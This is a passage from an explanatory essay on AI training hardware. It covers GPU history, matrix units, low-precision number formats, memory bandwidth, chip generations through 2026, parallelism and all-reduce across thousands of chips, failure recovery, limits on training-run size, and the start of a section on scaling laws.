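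Much of the work went into keeping the GPU supplied with data. The parameters stayed in the card's own memory throughout training, and the examples arrived in large batches. To show why this mattered, the paper reports that multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices took 20 milliseconds, with only 0.5% of that time spent on the calculation. That percentage can't be right, because the multiplication needs 2 billion FLOP, and doing it in 0.1 milliseconds would require about 30 times the card's peak speed. At peak speed it would take about 3 milliseconds, so moving data could still have taken most of the time.

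Intel, which makes CPUs, disputed the large speed-ups that many GPU papers reported. *Debunking the 100X GPU vs. CPU Myth*, a 2010 paper by Intel engineers (Lee, Kim and colleagues), compared the two kinds of chip on a range of highly parallel tasks and found that the GTX 280 was on average only 2.5 times faster than an Intel CPU. The blogger mrb objected that Intel had tested a two-year-old GPU against a recent four-core CPU. Both comparisons depend heavily on the choice of CPU. But Raina and colleagues used well-optimised CPU software, so a speed-up of 10 to 16 times over a desktop CPU of the time seems a fair estimate for neural networks.

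Google instead used a very large number of CPUs. In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) trained a network with a billion parameters on 1,000 machines with a total of 16,000 CPU cores. They split each copy of the network across 169 machines and trained it for three days on 10 million images from YouTube videos. The images had no labels, and the network learned only to reconstruct them. Even so, one of its units came to respond strongly to faces and could tell them from other images with 81.7% accuracy, compared with 64.8% for always answering "no face". After further training with labels, the network chose the correct category out of 22,000 for 15.8% of images, compared with about 9% for the best earlier system.

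Few research groups had 1,000 machines. Two years later, Adam Coates and colleagues at Stanford and Nvidia trained networks with a billion parameters in a couple of days on three machines, each with four GTX 680 graphics cards. That took roughly 600 GPU-hours, compared with 1.15 million core-hours for Google's network. A GPU was nowhere near 2,000 times as fast as a CPU core, so part of the difference must have had other causes. Coates and colleagues trained their network a few layers at a time, for instance, and linked their machines with much faster connections than usual.

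In *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*, Coates, Huval and colleagues (2013) also trained a network with 11 billion parameters on 16 machines, but it did worse than their network with 1.8 billion. The accuracy of the best unit for recognising faces fell from 88.2% to 86.5%, and that of the best unit for cats fell from 73.0% to 69.4%. GPUs had made very large networks affordable, but researchers didn't yet know how to benefit from the extra size. AlexNet had already made more productive use of two graphics cards, with labelled pictures and only 61 million parameters.

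### Matrix units

Dally (2024) calculates in *DL Efficiency Through Technology* that the peak speed of a single Nvidia chip for running neural networks rose about 5,000-fold between the K20X of 2012 and the B200 of 2024. He attributes a factor of 32 to shorter numbers, 12.5 to instructions that do more work, 3 to better manufacturing processes, 2 to larger chips and 2 to skipping zeros, which multiply to 4,800. Smaller transistors, which drove the progress of ordinary computers for decades, contributed only the factor of about three from manufacturing.

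The 12.5-fold gain comes from matrix units. Even on a GPU, each instruction has an overhead of about 30 picojoules for fetching and decoding it and collecting its numbers, by Dally's figures for an older manufacturing process. If the instruction does only one 16-bit multiply-add, the arithmetic takes 1.5 picojoules, a twentieth as much. In 2017, Nvidia's V100 introduced tensor cores, which multiply four-by-four matrices, using 64 multiply-adds for each multiplication. With this kind of instruction, the arithmetic takes 110 picojoules and the overhead is still 30, or about a fifth of the total.

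Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) use a systolic array, a grid of up to 256 by 256 multiply-add units. Each unit holds one weight. Inputs enter from one side and move one step across the grid each clock cycle. Every unit multiplies the passing input by its weight, adds the product to a running total from the unit above and passes the new total down. The chip therefore fetches each input once and uses it up to 256 times, with almost no control logic. Norman Jouppi, who led the design of the TPU at Google, estimates in *Architectures for the AI Era* (2025) that this reduces the energy overhead per calculation more than tenfold.

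The last factor of two in Dally's list depends on how the model is prepared. Since 2020, Nvidia's matrix units have been able to skip half the multiplications if two of every four neighbouring weights are zero. Developers have to prune a model to fit this pattern to get the speed-up.

### Shorter numbers

Multipliers for shorter numbers are smaller and use less energy. Multiplying two 32-bit numbers takes 3.7 picojoules and multiplying two 16-bit numbers takes 1.1, according to Dally's 2023 figures. The 16-bit multiplier also takes up about a fifth of the area of the 32-bit one, so a chip can hold more of them. Shorter numbers also take up less memory and are quicker to move.

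A floating-point number works like scientific notation. Some of its bits set the exponent, which determines how large or small the number can be, and others set the digits.

| Format | Exponent bits | Digit bits | Largest value | Next number above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.0000001 |
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 65,504 | 1.001 |
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.008 |
| FP8 (most precise version) | 4 | 3 | 448 | 1.125 |
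| FP4 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 1.5 |

Google's 16-bit format, BF16, has the same range as FP32 but fewer significant digits. Google's programmers had already been storing numbers this way to save space. Jouppi says the older FP16 format didn't have enough range for training.

The lost digits matter most in addition. Training changes each weight by tiny amounts, and in BF16, adding 0.001 to a weight of 1 leaves it at exactly 1, no matter how many times the computer repeats the step. Matrix units therefore multiply short numbers but add the products in 32 bits, and training programs usually also keep a 32-bit copy of the weights.

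With four bits, rounding is severe. FP4 can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, plus the negatives, so 2.5 has to become 2 or 3, an error of 20%. To make FP4 workable, the software divides the numbers into small groups, often of 16, and stores a separate scale factor for each, so that the few available values cover the range the group needs.

*Lincoln AI Computing Survey (LAICS) and Trends* (Reuther, Michaleas and colleagues, 2025) found that 16-bit numbers had become the default for training and 8-bit integers for inference. It also reports some good results from training with 8 and even 4 bits. How few bits are enough depends on the model and on how much error its users will accept. Jouppi warns that "one mistake in a billion can make the news".

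### When a chip waits for memory

As arithmetic came to need less energy, moving data took up a larger share of the energy used. By Dally's figures, reading a 32-bit number from ordinary memory outside the chip takes 640 picojoules, about 170 times as much as multiplying it. The stacks of high-bandwidth memory next to the processor use less energy per read and allow many more reads at once. Vertical wires connect the chips within a stack, and the first generations had 1,024 data wires per stack, compared with 64 for an ordinary memory module. Nvidia first used this memory in its P100 in 2016, and its Rubin chip of 2026 has eight stacks.

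A calculation's arithmetic intensity is the number of FLOP it performs for each byte it moves to or from memory. Nvidia's H100 can perform 989 trillion FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and move 3.35 trillion bytes per second, a ratio of 295 FLOP per byte. A calculation with a lower intensity has to wait for memory, which leaves some of the chip's arithmetic units idle.

A layer with 8,192 inputs and 8,192 units has 67 million weights. At 16 bits each, they take up 134 million bytes, which the H100 takes 40 microseconds to read. Processing one token takes 134 million FLOP, or 0.14 microseconds of arithmetic. The intensity is about 1 FLOP per byte, and the arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time.

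If the chip processes 100 tokens together, it reads the weights only once. The arithmetic now takes 14 microseconds, but the reading still takes 40. The two times are equal at about 295 tokens, or 320 if we also count the bytes for the layer's inputs and outputs. With 1,000 tokens, the arithmetic takes 136 microseconds and memory no longer limits the speed.

Training processes many thousands of tokens at a time, so its large matrix multiplications can keep the arithmetic units busy. A chatbot writes its answer one token at a time, and Reuther and colleagues find that generative models therefore need more bandwidth for the same amount of arithmetic. Using 8-bit numbers helps in both cases because it halves the time needed to read the weights and do the arithmetic.

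### Accelerator generations to 2026

The table gives peak speeds in trillions of FLOP/s, without the doubling for skipped zeros. A dash means that the chip doesn't support the format or that no figure is available.

| Chip | Year | 16-bit | 8-bit floating point | 4-bit floating point | Bandwidth (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GTX 580 | 2010 | 1.6 (32-bit) | – | – | 0.19 |
| Nvidia K20X | 2012 | 3.9 (32-bit) | – | – | 0.25 |
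| Nvidia P100 | 2016 | 21 | – | – | 0.73 |
| Nvidia V100 | 2017 | 125 | – | – | 0.90 |
| Nvidia A100 | 2020 | 312 | – | – | 2.0 |
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 989 | 1,979 | – | 3.35 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2024 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 8.0 |
| Google Ironwood | 2025 | 2,300 | 4,600 | – | 7.4 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 2026 | 4,000 | 17,500 | 35,000 | 19.2 |
| Google TPU 8t | 2026 | – | – | 12,600 | 6.5 |

Headline speedups often come from comparing different precisions. Nvidia advertises 50,000 trillion FLOP/s for Rubin, which is 50 times the H100's 16-bit speed, but Rubin reaches that speed only with 4-bit numbers and when it can skip zeros. With 16-bit numbers and no skipping, it is about four times as fast as the H100. Dally's 5,000-fold gain also comes from comparing different precisions, 32-bit on the K20X and 4-bit on the B200. Using the B200's 16-bit speed instead gives a gain of about 640-fold.

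Memory bandwidth has grown more slowly than arithmetic speed. From the GTX 580 to the H100, bandwidth grew 17-fold, while peak speed grew more than 600-fold, partly because of the change from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. To keep the chip busy, a calculation must therefore do 295 FLOP per byte of data, up from 8. Rubin lowers this to 208 with 16-bit numbers, but with 4-bit numbers it is about 1,800. Tom's Hardware's *Google splits its TPU into two chips for the first time* reports that Google's TPU 8t even has 11.5% less bandwidth than Ironwood, apparently because slower memory is cheaper and easier to make. Google also sells a version for inference, the TPU 8i, which NAND Research lists with a lower peak speed and about a third more bandwidth than the 8t.

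### The hardware lottery

Neural networks benefited from GPUs because their computation is mostly matrix multiplication, which GPUs do quickly. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) argues that ideas often succeed because they suit the available hardware and software, rather than because they are better than the alternatives.

Hooker's main example is neural networks. By 1989, researchers had both backpropagation and convolutional networks, but most of the field didn't consider deep networks promising until the 2010s. She blames this delay largely on CPUs. Many of the specialized AI computers of the 1980s were built for logic programming, the dominant approach at the time, and chips for neural networks were too expensive to develop without a mass market, which video games later provided by accident.

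The early GPU experiments support this account, although Hooker overstates one of them. She writes that Coates and colleagues matched Google's 16,000 cores with two CPU cores and four GPUs, but they used 12 GPUs in three machines with eight CPU cores each. A larger difficulty is that AlexNet needed new data as well as faster hardware. Its 1.2 million labelled pictures came from ImageNet, which appeared only in 2009. Faster chips in 1995 would probably have helped neural networks, but nobody can say by how much.

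Hooker thinks that specialised chips make the hardware lottery worse. She cites two Google researchers, Paul Barham and Michael Isard, who worked with capsule networks, which are designed to track how the parts of an object fit together. These networks ran reasonably well on CPUs but very poorly on GPUs and TPUs because their unusual steps don't fit matrix units. This is good evidence that unusual ideas are harder to test, but it doesn't show that the field lost a better method, since capsule networks might have failed on any chip. Hooker acknowledges that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware.

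*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chips optimised for transformers could likewise hold back text diffusion models, which refine a whole passage in several rounds instead of writing it token by token.

Researchers can also fit their software to existing chips or encourage manufacturers to build new ones. The first GPU code from Coates and colleagues ran at less than a third of peak speed because each unit in the network took its input from its own patch of the picture. They changed the network so that blocks of units shared the same patch, which turned the work into ordinary matrix multiplication and raised the speed to between 65% and 82% of the card's speed on dense matrices. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends that researchers write algorithms and software for new kinds of chip before those chips are widely available, which would give manufacturers a reason to build them.

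So far, chip makers have mostly designed chips for ideas that had already succeeded. Google's *Our eighth generation TPUs* says that the on-chip memory of the TPU 8i was sized for today's reasoning models. Commercial pressure makes this hard to avoid, because a new chip costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years to develop, by Hooker's estimate, and a manufacturer needs customers who will still want it several years later.

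Reuther and colleagues were "pleasantly surprised" by the variety of chip designs on the market, including non-GPU designs from Groq and Cerebras. This variety partly answers Hooker, because a method that runs badly on one design may run well on another. But nearly all of these chip makers want to run the same popular models. At an event described in the Computer History Museum's *The Silicon Gold Rush* (2026), Dally and Jouppi agreed that AI work pushes designers towards matrix units, high memory bandwidth and fast links between chips.

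The same chip can supply far more FLOP to some methods than to others. Rubin can perform 4,000 trillion FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers in its matrix units, but only 130 trillion with ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, so a method that needs the latter gets about a thirtieth as many FLOP. The enormous growth of compute since 2010 therefore mainly benefited methods built on matrix multiplication. This can help explain why neural networks overtook other approaches, but we can't infer from it how those approaches would have done with equally suitable chips.

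This also makes it harder to divide the credit between hardware and methods. The transformer, for example, replaced networks that read a text one word at a time. In training, it processes all the words at once, which suits GPUs much better. Some of its advantage therefore comes from a better method and some from a better fit with the chips, and a comparison that counts only FLOP misses the second part.

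## How thousands of chips are joined into one training machine

Developers train the largest AI models on thousands of chips because a single chip has too little memory and would take far too long. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, for example, has 405 billion parameters. During training, the computer stores about 12 bytes for each one, which cover the parameter itself and two running averages that help determine how far to adjust it. That comes to 4.9 trillion bytes. An Nvidia H100 holds 80 billion bytes, so storing these numbers alone would take 61 H100s. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* puts 54 days of the training run at 880,000 GPU-days, or about 2,400 years on one H100.

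Splitting the work is difficult because each training step depends on the one before. In each step, the computer uses a batch of tokens to calculate the gradients (how the loss would change with each parameter), then uses them to adjust the parameters for the next step. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on the model, describes batches that grew from 4 million to 16 million tokens during training. Thousands of chips can share the work within a step, but they all have to finish before the next one begins.

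### Four ways to split the work

Large training runs combine several methods of splitting the work among chips. *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) compares the data that each method requires chips to send.

| Method | What developers split | What the chips send |
|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | The batch | Gradients for every parameter, once per step |
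| Tensor parallelism | The weight matrix of each layer | Partial sums, several times per block of layers |
| Pipeline parallelism | The sequence of layers | The output for each token, wherever one group's layers end |
| Expert parallelism | The experts in a mixture-of-experts model | The numbers for each token, to the chip with its expert |

In data parallelism, each chip or group of chips has a full copy of the model and computes gradients from its own share of the batch. The chips then add up the gradients from all the shares, and every copy makes the same adjustment, so the copies stay identical.

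Tensor parallelism splits the matrix multiplication inside a layer across chips. If one chip has the weights for half of the inputs and another has the rest, each can calculate only part of every unit's total. The chips have to add these parts together before the next layer can start. This happens so often that tensor parallelism needs the fastest links between chips.

In pipeline parallelism, one group of chips holds the first few layers, another holds the next few, and so on. Each group, called a stage, sends its output to the next. These messages are fairly small. In *Efficient Pre-Training of LLMs via Topology-Aware Communication Alignment*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2025) calculate message sizes of 30 MB for pipeline parallelism and 2 GB for data parallelism for a model with 7 billion parameters.

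The main cost of a pipeline is idle time. If the whole batch went through 16 stages in one piece, 15 of them would always be idle. Developers therefore cut the batch into microbatches, so that one stage can process the first microbatch while the stage before it processes the second. With p stages and m microbatches, the share of time lost is

(p − 1) / (p − 1 + m)

With 16 pipeline stages and 16 microbatches, the chips are idle 48% of the time. If each stage holds four separate pieces of the model instead of one continuous piece, every microbatch passes through the pipeline four times. This reduces idle time to 19%, but the chips must send each other more messages.

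A newer schedule can remove the idle time entirely by reordering the backward pass. Each stage first does the matrix multiplication that gives the change in loss with respect to the previous stage's output, since the previous stage needs only that result to continue the backward pass. The stage calculates the gradients for its own weights later, when its chips would otherwise be idle.

Expert parallelism divides the parallel blocks of a mixture-of-experts model, called experts, among the chips. The model chooses experts for each token as it runs, so any chip may have to send data to any other. Yoshizawa notes in *An Information-Geometric Framework for OCS-Reconfigurable Interconnect Topology in Large-Scale AI Clusters* (2026) that this traffic changes over time. If too many tokens need the same expert, the other chips have to wait for the chip that holds it.

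Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on up to 16,384 H100s with three of these methods. The eight GPUs in each server split every layer between them (tensor parallelism), 16 servers formed a pipeline that held one complete copy of the model, and 128 copies split each batch between them (data parallelism), for a total of 8 × 16 × 128 = 16,384 GPUs. Tensor parallelism stayed inside the server because it needs the most bandwidth and the shortest delays. Data parallelism ran over the most distant connections because it tolerates delays best. For texts of up to 131,072 tokens, Meta also split each text among 16 groups of chips and reduced the number of copies to eight.

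### How all-reduce adds up the gradients

Data parallelism depends on an operation called all-reduce. Each of N chips starts with its own list of gradients, and all-reduce gives every chip the sum of those lists. If every chip sent its whole list to every other chip, each would receive N − 1 lists, which would be impractical with a thousand chips.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph derive the least that the chips have to receive. Take a single gradient, for which each chip has its own value, and suppose that every message contains one number, the sum so far. Before any chip can have the complete total, the other N − 1 values have to reach it, directly or through other chips. That takes at least N − 1 messages. The remaining N − 1 chips don't have the total yet, so each needs at least one more message. The minimum is therefore 2(N − 1) messages, and each of the N chips receives on average

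2(N − 1) / N

numbers for every gradient.

A two-stage procedure achieves this minimum. The list is divided into N equal parts, and each of the N chips handles one. In the reduce-scatter stage, each chip receives the other chips' values for its part and adds them to its own, so it receives N − 1 pieces, each 1/N of the list. In the all-gather stage, the chips send each other the finished totals, and each again receives N − 1 pieces of that size. Each chip receives 1.5 times the length of the list when there are four chips and 1.998 times when there are a thousand, so the amount per chip hardly grows as developers add more.

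For a model with 70 billion parameters and two bytes per gradient, the list of gradients takes up 140 GB, so each chip receives about 280 GB in every step. The GPUs in Meta's Llama clusters had network connections of 400 gigabits per second, or 50 GB per second. At that speed, the exchange would take 5.6 seconds.

Spending 5.6 seconds exchanging gradients would take about as long as an entire training step for a real model with 70 billion parameters. Apertus, an open Swiss model of that size, trained on up to 4,096 GPUs. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) reports a batch of 16.8 million tokens and a speed of 723 tokens per second per GPU, which works out to 5.7 seconds per step. Adding the exchange would have almost doubled the time per step.

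### How developers shorten the wait

Faster links are one solution. Each GPU in Nvidia's Rubin generation has a network connection of 1.6 terabits per second, according to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*. That would cut the exchange to 1.4 seconds. (StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026* lists 1.6 terabytes, eight times as much, which is apparently a misprint.) Within a rack, each Rubin GPU can receive 1.8 terabytes per second, which would cut the exchange to 0.16 seconds, but those links join only 72 GPUs.

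Splitting the model among chips reduces the gradient data each chip exchanges, which helps even with slower links, and an H100 couldn't hold 140 GB of gradients anyway. Suppose tensor and pipeline parallelism divide each copy of the model among 32 chips. Each chip holds 1/32 of the parameters and exchanges gradients only with the chips that hold the same part of other copies. It receives 8.75 GB instead of 280 GB, which takes 0.18 seconds at 50 GB per second. But both kinds of parallelism add traffic of their own.

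Sharding saves memory by dividing up numbers that every copy of the model would otherwise store in full. After the reduce-scatter stage, each chip has the final gradients for one part of the list. It can update just the matching parameters and send out their new values in the all-gather stage, so it needs to store the running averages only for its own part. The amount of traffic stays the same. Developers can save more memory by sharding the parameters too, but the chips then have to fetch them from each other during the forward and backward passes. For Llama, Meta kept the fetched parameters on each chip after the forward pass to avoid fetching them again for the backward pass.

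The chips can also exchange gradients while they are still calculating. The backward pass starts with the last layer, so the chips can send that layer's gradients while they work through the rest of the model. Si, Balaji and colleagues (2025) write in *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* that most of the traffic from data parallelism can often overlap with calculation in this way. Traffic from tensor parallelism is harder to overlap because the next calculation depends on the result.

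Every exchange also has a fixed delay, no matter how little data it moves. He et al. measured that operations such as all-reduce need messages of about 256 MB to use the full bandwidth. The Apertus team found that many small exchanges were slowing training and combined them into fewer, larger ones. After this and several other fixes, Apertus trained on 4,096 GPUs at about 80% of the speed that perfect scaling from fewer GPUs would have given, with the batch size held constant.

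Network switches can do some of the addition too. If a switch adds up the gradients as they pass through, each chip sends its gradients once and receives the total once, so it receives about half as much data. Nvidia's newest rack switches include arithmetic units for this.

Even with such methods, communication takes a lot of time. He and colleagues report that it accounts for 30% to 50% of training time at ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, although some of that may overlap with calculation.

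### Links within and between racks

Chips that are close together have much faster links than chips that are far apart. Within a server or rack, Nvidia's GPUs are connected by NVLink. The H100 servers that trained Llama joined eight GPUs this way. Since the Blackwell generation, Nvidia has sold racks in which switches let any of 72 GPUs send data to any other. For a Rubin rack, Nvidia gives a bandwidth of 3.6 TB per second per GPU, counting both directions, and 260 TB per second in total. That is twice the bandwidth of a Blackwell rack.

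Data centres connect racks with either InfiniBand, which is common in supercomputers, or a version of Ethernet, the standard for ordinary computer networks. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model over Ethernet and the smaller ones over InfiniBand. Both networks ran at 400 gigabits per second, and Meta tuned them to perform equally well.

In Meta's Ethernet network, each rack has 16 GPUs, 192 racks form a pod of 3,072 GPUs, and eight pods form a cluster of about 24,000. All the GPUs in a pod can send data at full speed at the same time, but the links between pods have only a seventh of the capacity needed to do the same across the cluster. Meta could save money on those links because it arranged the work to keep most of the traffic inside the pods.

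Where work is placed matters because most GPUs never exchange data directly. In tests by He and colleagues on ByteDance's network, messages between pipeline stages lost up to 70% of their bandwidth when they crossed between sections of the network, and operations such as all-reduce lost up to 17%. Software that assigns GPUs that are close together to each communicating group sped up a run on more than 9,600 GPUs by 10.6%. The gain was only about 2% in tests with 96 GPUs. It grew with model size, but the 10.6% comes from a single run.

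Google puts many more chips on its fastest links. A pod of its TPU 8t training chips has 9,600 chips in a three-dimensional torus, a grid in which each chip is linked to its six nearest neighbours and the last chip in every row is linked back to the first. Google says the pod has two petabytes of memory in total and a peak speed of 121 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s with 4-bit numbers.

The drawback of a torus is that messages to distant chips have to pass through many others. In a torus of 8 by 8 by 16 chips, the farthest chip is halfway around the ring in each dimension, which is 4 + 4 + 8 = 16 steps away. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) says that the torus works well for ordinary training, in which chips mostly exchange data with their neighbours. It is less suitable for mixture-of-experts models, in which any chip may need to reach any other.

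A separate network called Virgo can join up to 134,000 TPU 8t chips. Siman-Tov and Singh (2026) say in *Introducing Virgo Network, Google’s scale-out AI data center fabric* that its latency, the delay before data arrives, is 40% lower than in the previous generation. For still larger runs, Google connects several sites through a third network. Google says this combination of networks and software allows near-linear scaling for up to a million chips, meaning that doubling the number of chips almost doubles the speed, but its announcements include no measurements from a run of that size.

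### Meta's network for more than 100,000 GPUs

Meta has published measurements from a cluster that occupies several buildings. Latency between GPUs in different racks is 7 times as high as between two GPUs in the same rack, rising to 15 times between zones of a building and 30 times between buildings. Si and colleagues attribute this mainly to the additional switches and longer cables. Meta also increased the capacity of the links between zones from a seventh of full capacity to more than a third.

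A sender can use a connection's full bandwidth despite high latency if it keeps enough data in transit. On a connection of 50 GB per second with a delay of 30 microseconds, it needs 1.5 MB in transit at any moment. The link is idle part of the time if there is less, and much more can congest the switches.

Meta also wrote its own communication software, NCCLX, based on Nvidia's NCCL. Nvidia's version copies data to a temporary location before sending it and uses some of the GPU's processors to manage the transfer. NCCLX can send data directly from its original location and have the CPU manage the transfer, so the whole GPU can keep calculating. For Meta's Llama 4 models, this shortened each training step by up to 12%. Starting a job on 96,000 GPUs became up to 11 times faster. These are Meta's best results, and typical gains may be smaller.

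*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a test on about 98,000 H100s in four buildings. The team trained 12 copies of a model with several trillion parameters and kept the GPUs for each copy close together, so that only the exchange of gradients crossed between buildings. Each GPU ran at about 450 trillion FLOP/s, or 45% of its peak speed for 16-bit numbers, compared with 400 trillion in the Llama run on 16,384 GPUs. Using six times as many chips therefore didn't lower utilisation when there were no failures.

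### When one chip fails

Llama 3.1 405B's training stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. Problems with GPUs and their memory caused 268 of these interruptions, or 64%, by the counts in Meta's table (the accompanying text gives 58.7%). Software bugs caused 54, and network switches and cables caused 35.

Every training step needs results from all the chips, so a single failure can stop the whole run. The operators then have to replace the faulty part and restart from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model and its running averages. Meta automated most of this work and needed significant manual intervention only three times. Despite the failures, it spent more than 90% of the time on useful training.

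The 16,384 GPUs averaged one interruption about every 50,000 GPU-hours. At that rate, a single GPU would be interrupted once in six years, a cluster of 100,000 every 30 minutes, and a cluster of a million every three minutes.

Failure rates differ so much between clusters that these projections are very rough. *TrainMover* (2024) cites a Meta figure of 7.9 hours between failures for jobs on 1,024 GPUs, or about 8,000 GPU-hours per failure. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that 100,000 GPUs have a failure every 18 minutes, or one per 30,000 GPU-hours. But their job on 32,000 GPUs had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. At that rate, with eight GPUs per server, 100,000 GPUs would have a failure every 50 minutes. The larger cluster may have had less reliable hardware, or the estimate may be too pessimistic.

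Saving checkpoints more often reduces the work lost in a failure but takes up more time. If saving takes c seconds, the cluster fails every F seconds on average, and the operators save every t seconds, the share of time lost is

c/t + t/(2F)

A failure is equally likely at any point between checkpoints, so on average it loses half an interval of work. The second term is therefore half the interval divided by F. The loss is smallest when t = √(2cF). For Llama, Epoch AI estimates that saving took 2.5 seconds, so the best interval was about four minutes and the loss about 2%. With a failure every 30 minutes, the loss would be about 5%. Chips can also save checkpoints in each other's memory, which is faster than writing them to storage. Epoch AI concludes that failures won't limit the size of training runs.

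Meta's experience suggests that restarting after a failure is a bigger problem than saving checkpoints. On 98,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues needed up to ten minutes to find replacement GPUs, reconnect the chips, load the checkpoint and get through the slow first training step. Connecting the chips took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs but about 200 seconds with 98,000. If a cluster fails every 18 minutes and takes ten minutes to recover, it trains only 44% of the time. If it failed every 50 minutes, it would train 80% of the time.

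The researchers restart only the copy of the model that contains the broken GPU, while the other 11 copies continue with a slightly smaller batch. When the repaired copy returns, it downloads the current parameters from a healthy copy and contributes zeros to the sum of the gradients until it has caught up. In the test, this reduced the time when all training stopped from ten minutes to three. The researchers calculate that the cluster would then do useful work 80% of the time even with a failure every 18 minutes. They tried the method only once at full scale, with a single deliberate failure. In longer experiments on 256 GPUs, removing and restoring copies did no visible lasting harm to the models.

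Some faults corrupt results without stopping the chip. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) reports Google's estimate that this happened every week or two during training of its Gemini models. In Meta's training job on 32,000 GPUs, such errors and other numerical problems caused 37 interruptions, which engineers traced to seven servers. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of two trillion suddenly jumped to values above ten million.

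A chip that slows down can also delay thousands of others. During the Llama run, Meta noticed that the whole cluster was 1% to 2% slower around midday because the heat made GPUs reduce their speed. When all the chips paused or resumed together, the data centre's power use could change by tens of megawatts.

### How large a training run could get

Training compute can't grow indefinitely by adding chips. To train a larger model in the same time, developers need more chips, and each chip gets a smaller piece of every matrix multiplication. Halving all three dimensions of a piece cuts the arithmetic to an eighth but cuts the data the chip has to move only to a quarter. Once the pieces are small enough, moving the data takes longer than doing the arithmetic.

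Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that a three-month training run on H100s in servers of eight can reach about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP before utilisation falls below 80% of what a single GPU can sustain. That limit is 40 times the training compute of Grok 4. The limit for the older A100 is higher, at 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, because its arithmetic is slower relative to its links.

Above about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, a three-month run becomes impossible even at low utilisation. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* calls this the latency wall. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that the model has 100 blocks of two layers each and that each matrix multiplication, including communication, takes at least 9 microseconds. The forward and backward passes together involve four multiplications per block that have to happen one after another, so a training step takes at least

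4 × 100 × 9 microseconds = 3.6 milliseconds

About 2.2 billion such steps fit in three months. With a batch of 4 million tokens, that is 9 × 10¹⁵ tokens. At 20 training tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb, that is enough to train a model with about 4.4 × 10¹⁴ parameters. The 6ND rule, which estimates six FLOP per parameter per token, then gives a total of 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. Adding chips doesn't help because arithmetic no longer determines how long each step takes.

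These estimates are optimistic in assuming that chips never fail. They are also very sensitive to their inputs. Doubling the batch size, halving the number of layers, or halving the latency quadruples the largest possible run. The estimates could therefore be off by a factor of ten or even a hundred.

Better hardware would help most if it improved both bandwidth and latency. The table gives the size at which utilisation starts to fall under different assumptions about the network.

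| H100s with | Limit for efficient training |
|---|---|
| The existing network | 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| A tenth of the latency | 10²⁹ FLOP |
| NVLink between all chips | 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| NVLink between all chips and a tenth of the latency | 5 × 10³¹ FLOP |

Larger batches could help even more, because each step would process more tokens. But beyond a point called the critical batch size, extra tokens hardly make a step more useful. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that the critical batch size grows with the sixth root of training compute. Researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek found faster growth, closer to the cube root, which would raise the limit for efficient training to 3 × 10³³ FLOP. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider that rather optimistic. Models with fewer but wider layers would also be easier to split, though Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found little research on how much quality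 such models would lose.

Newer evidence suggests that the limits are higher than Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimated. Llama 3.1 405B and Apertus both used batches of about 16 million tokens, four times what the latency calculation assumes. If everything else stayed the same, that would raise the latency wall 16-fold. Hardware has also improved. A Rubin rack has 36 times the 16-bit computing speed and network bandwidth of a server with eight H100s. A run therefore needs far fewer racks than servers, and developers can cut each matrix into fewer pieces. With the figures for a Rubin rack, their bandwidth formula gives a limit of about 5 × 10³¹ FLOP, up from 2 × 10²⁸. At their original batch size, latency would then be the tighter constraint, reducing utilisation above about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

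No published run has come close to these limits. Meta's cluster of 98,000 GPUs, running for three months without interruptions at the speed it reached, would perform about 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a sixtieth of even the original limit. Frequent restarts were a much bigger threat to that cluster's efficiency than slow links.

Cost could also limit the size of a training run before latency does. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate that a run of 10³⁰ FLOP would have cost more than a trillion dollars at September 2024 rental prices for H100s.

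## How more compute makes a model better

Developers pay for larger training runs because more compute predictably lowers a language model's loss. They can train a series of small models, fit a curve to the results and estimate the loss of a model that would cost hundreds of times as much to train. Researchers call such a curve a scaling law.

To measure the loss, the computer runs the model on a text and records the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities. A loss of 2 means that the model typically gives the right token a probability of e⁻², or about 14%.

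### Power laws

Most scaling laws are power laws, which have the form

y = a / xᵇ

In a power law where y is proportional to x^(−b), y falls by the same percentage every time x doubles, and a larger b means a larger fall. If b is 0.5, making x four times as large halves y. If b is 0.05, halving y takes about a million times as much x. A power law is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes, so researchers can easily see whether their results follow one and extend the line.

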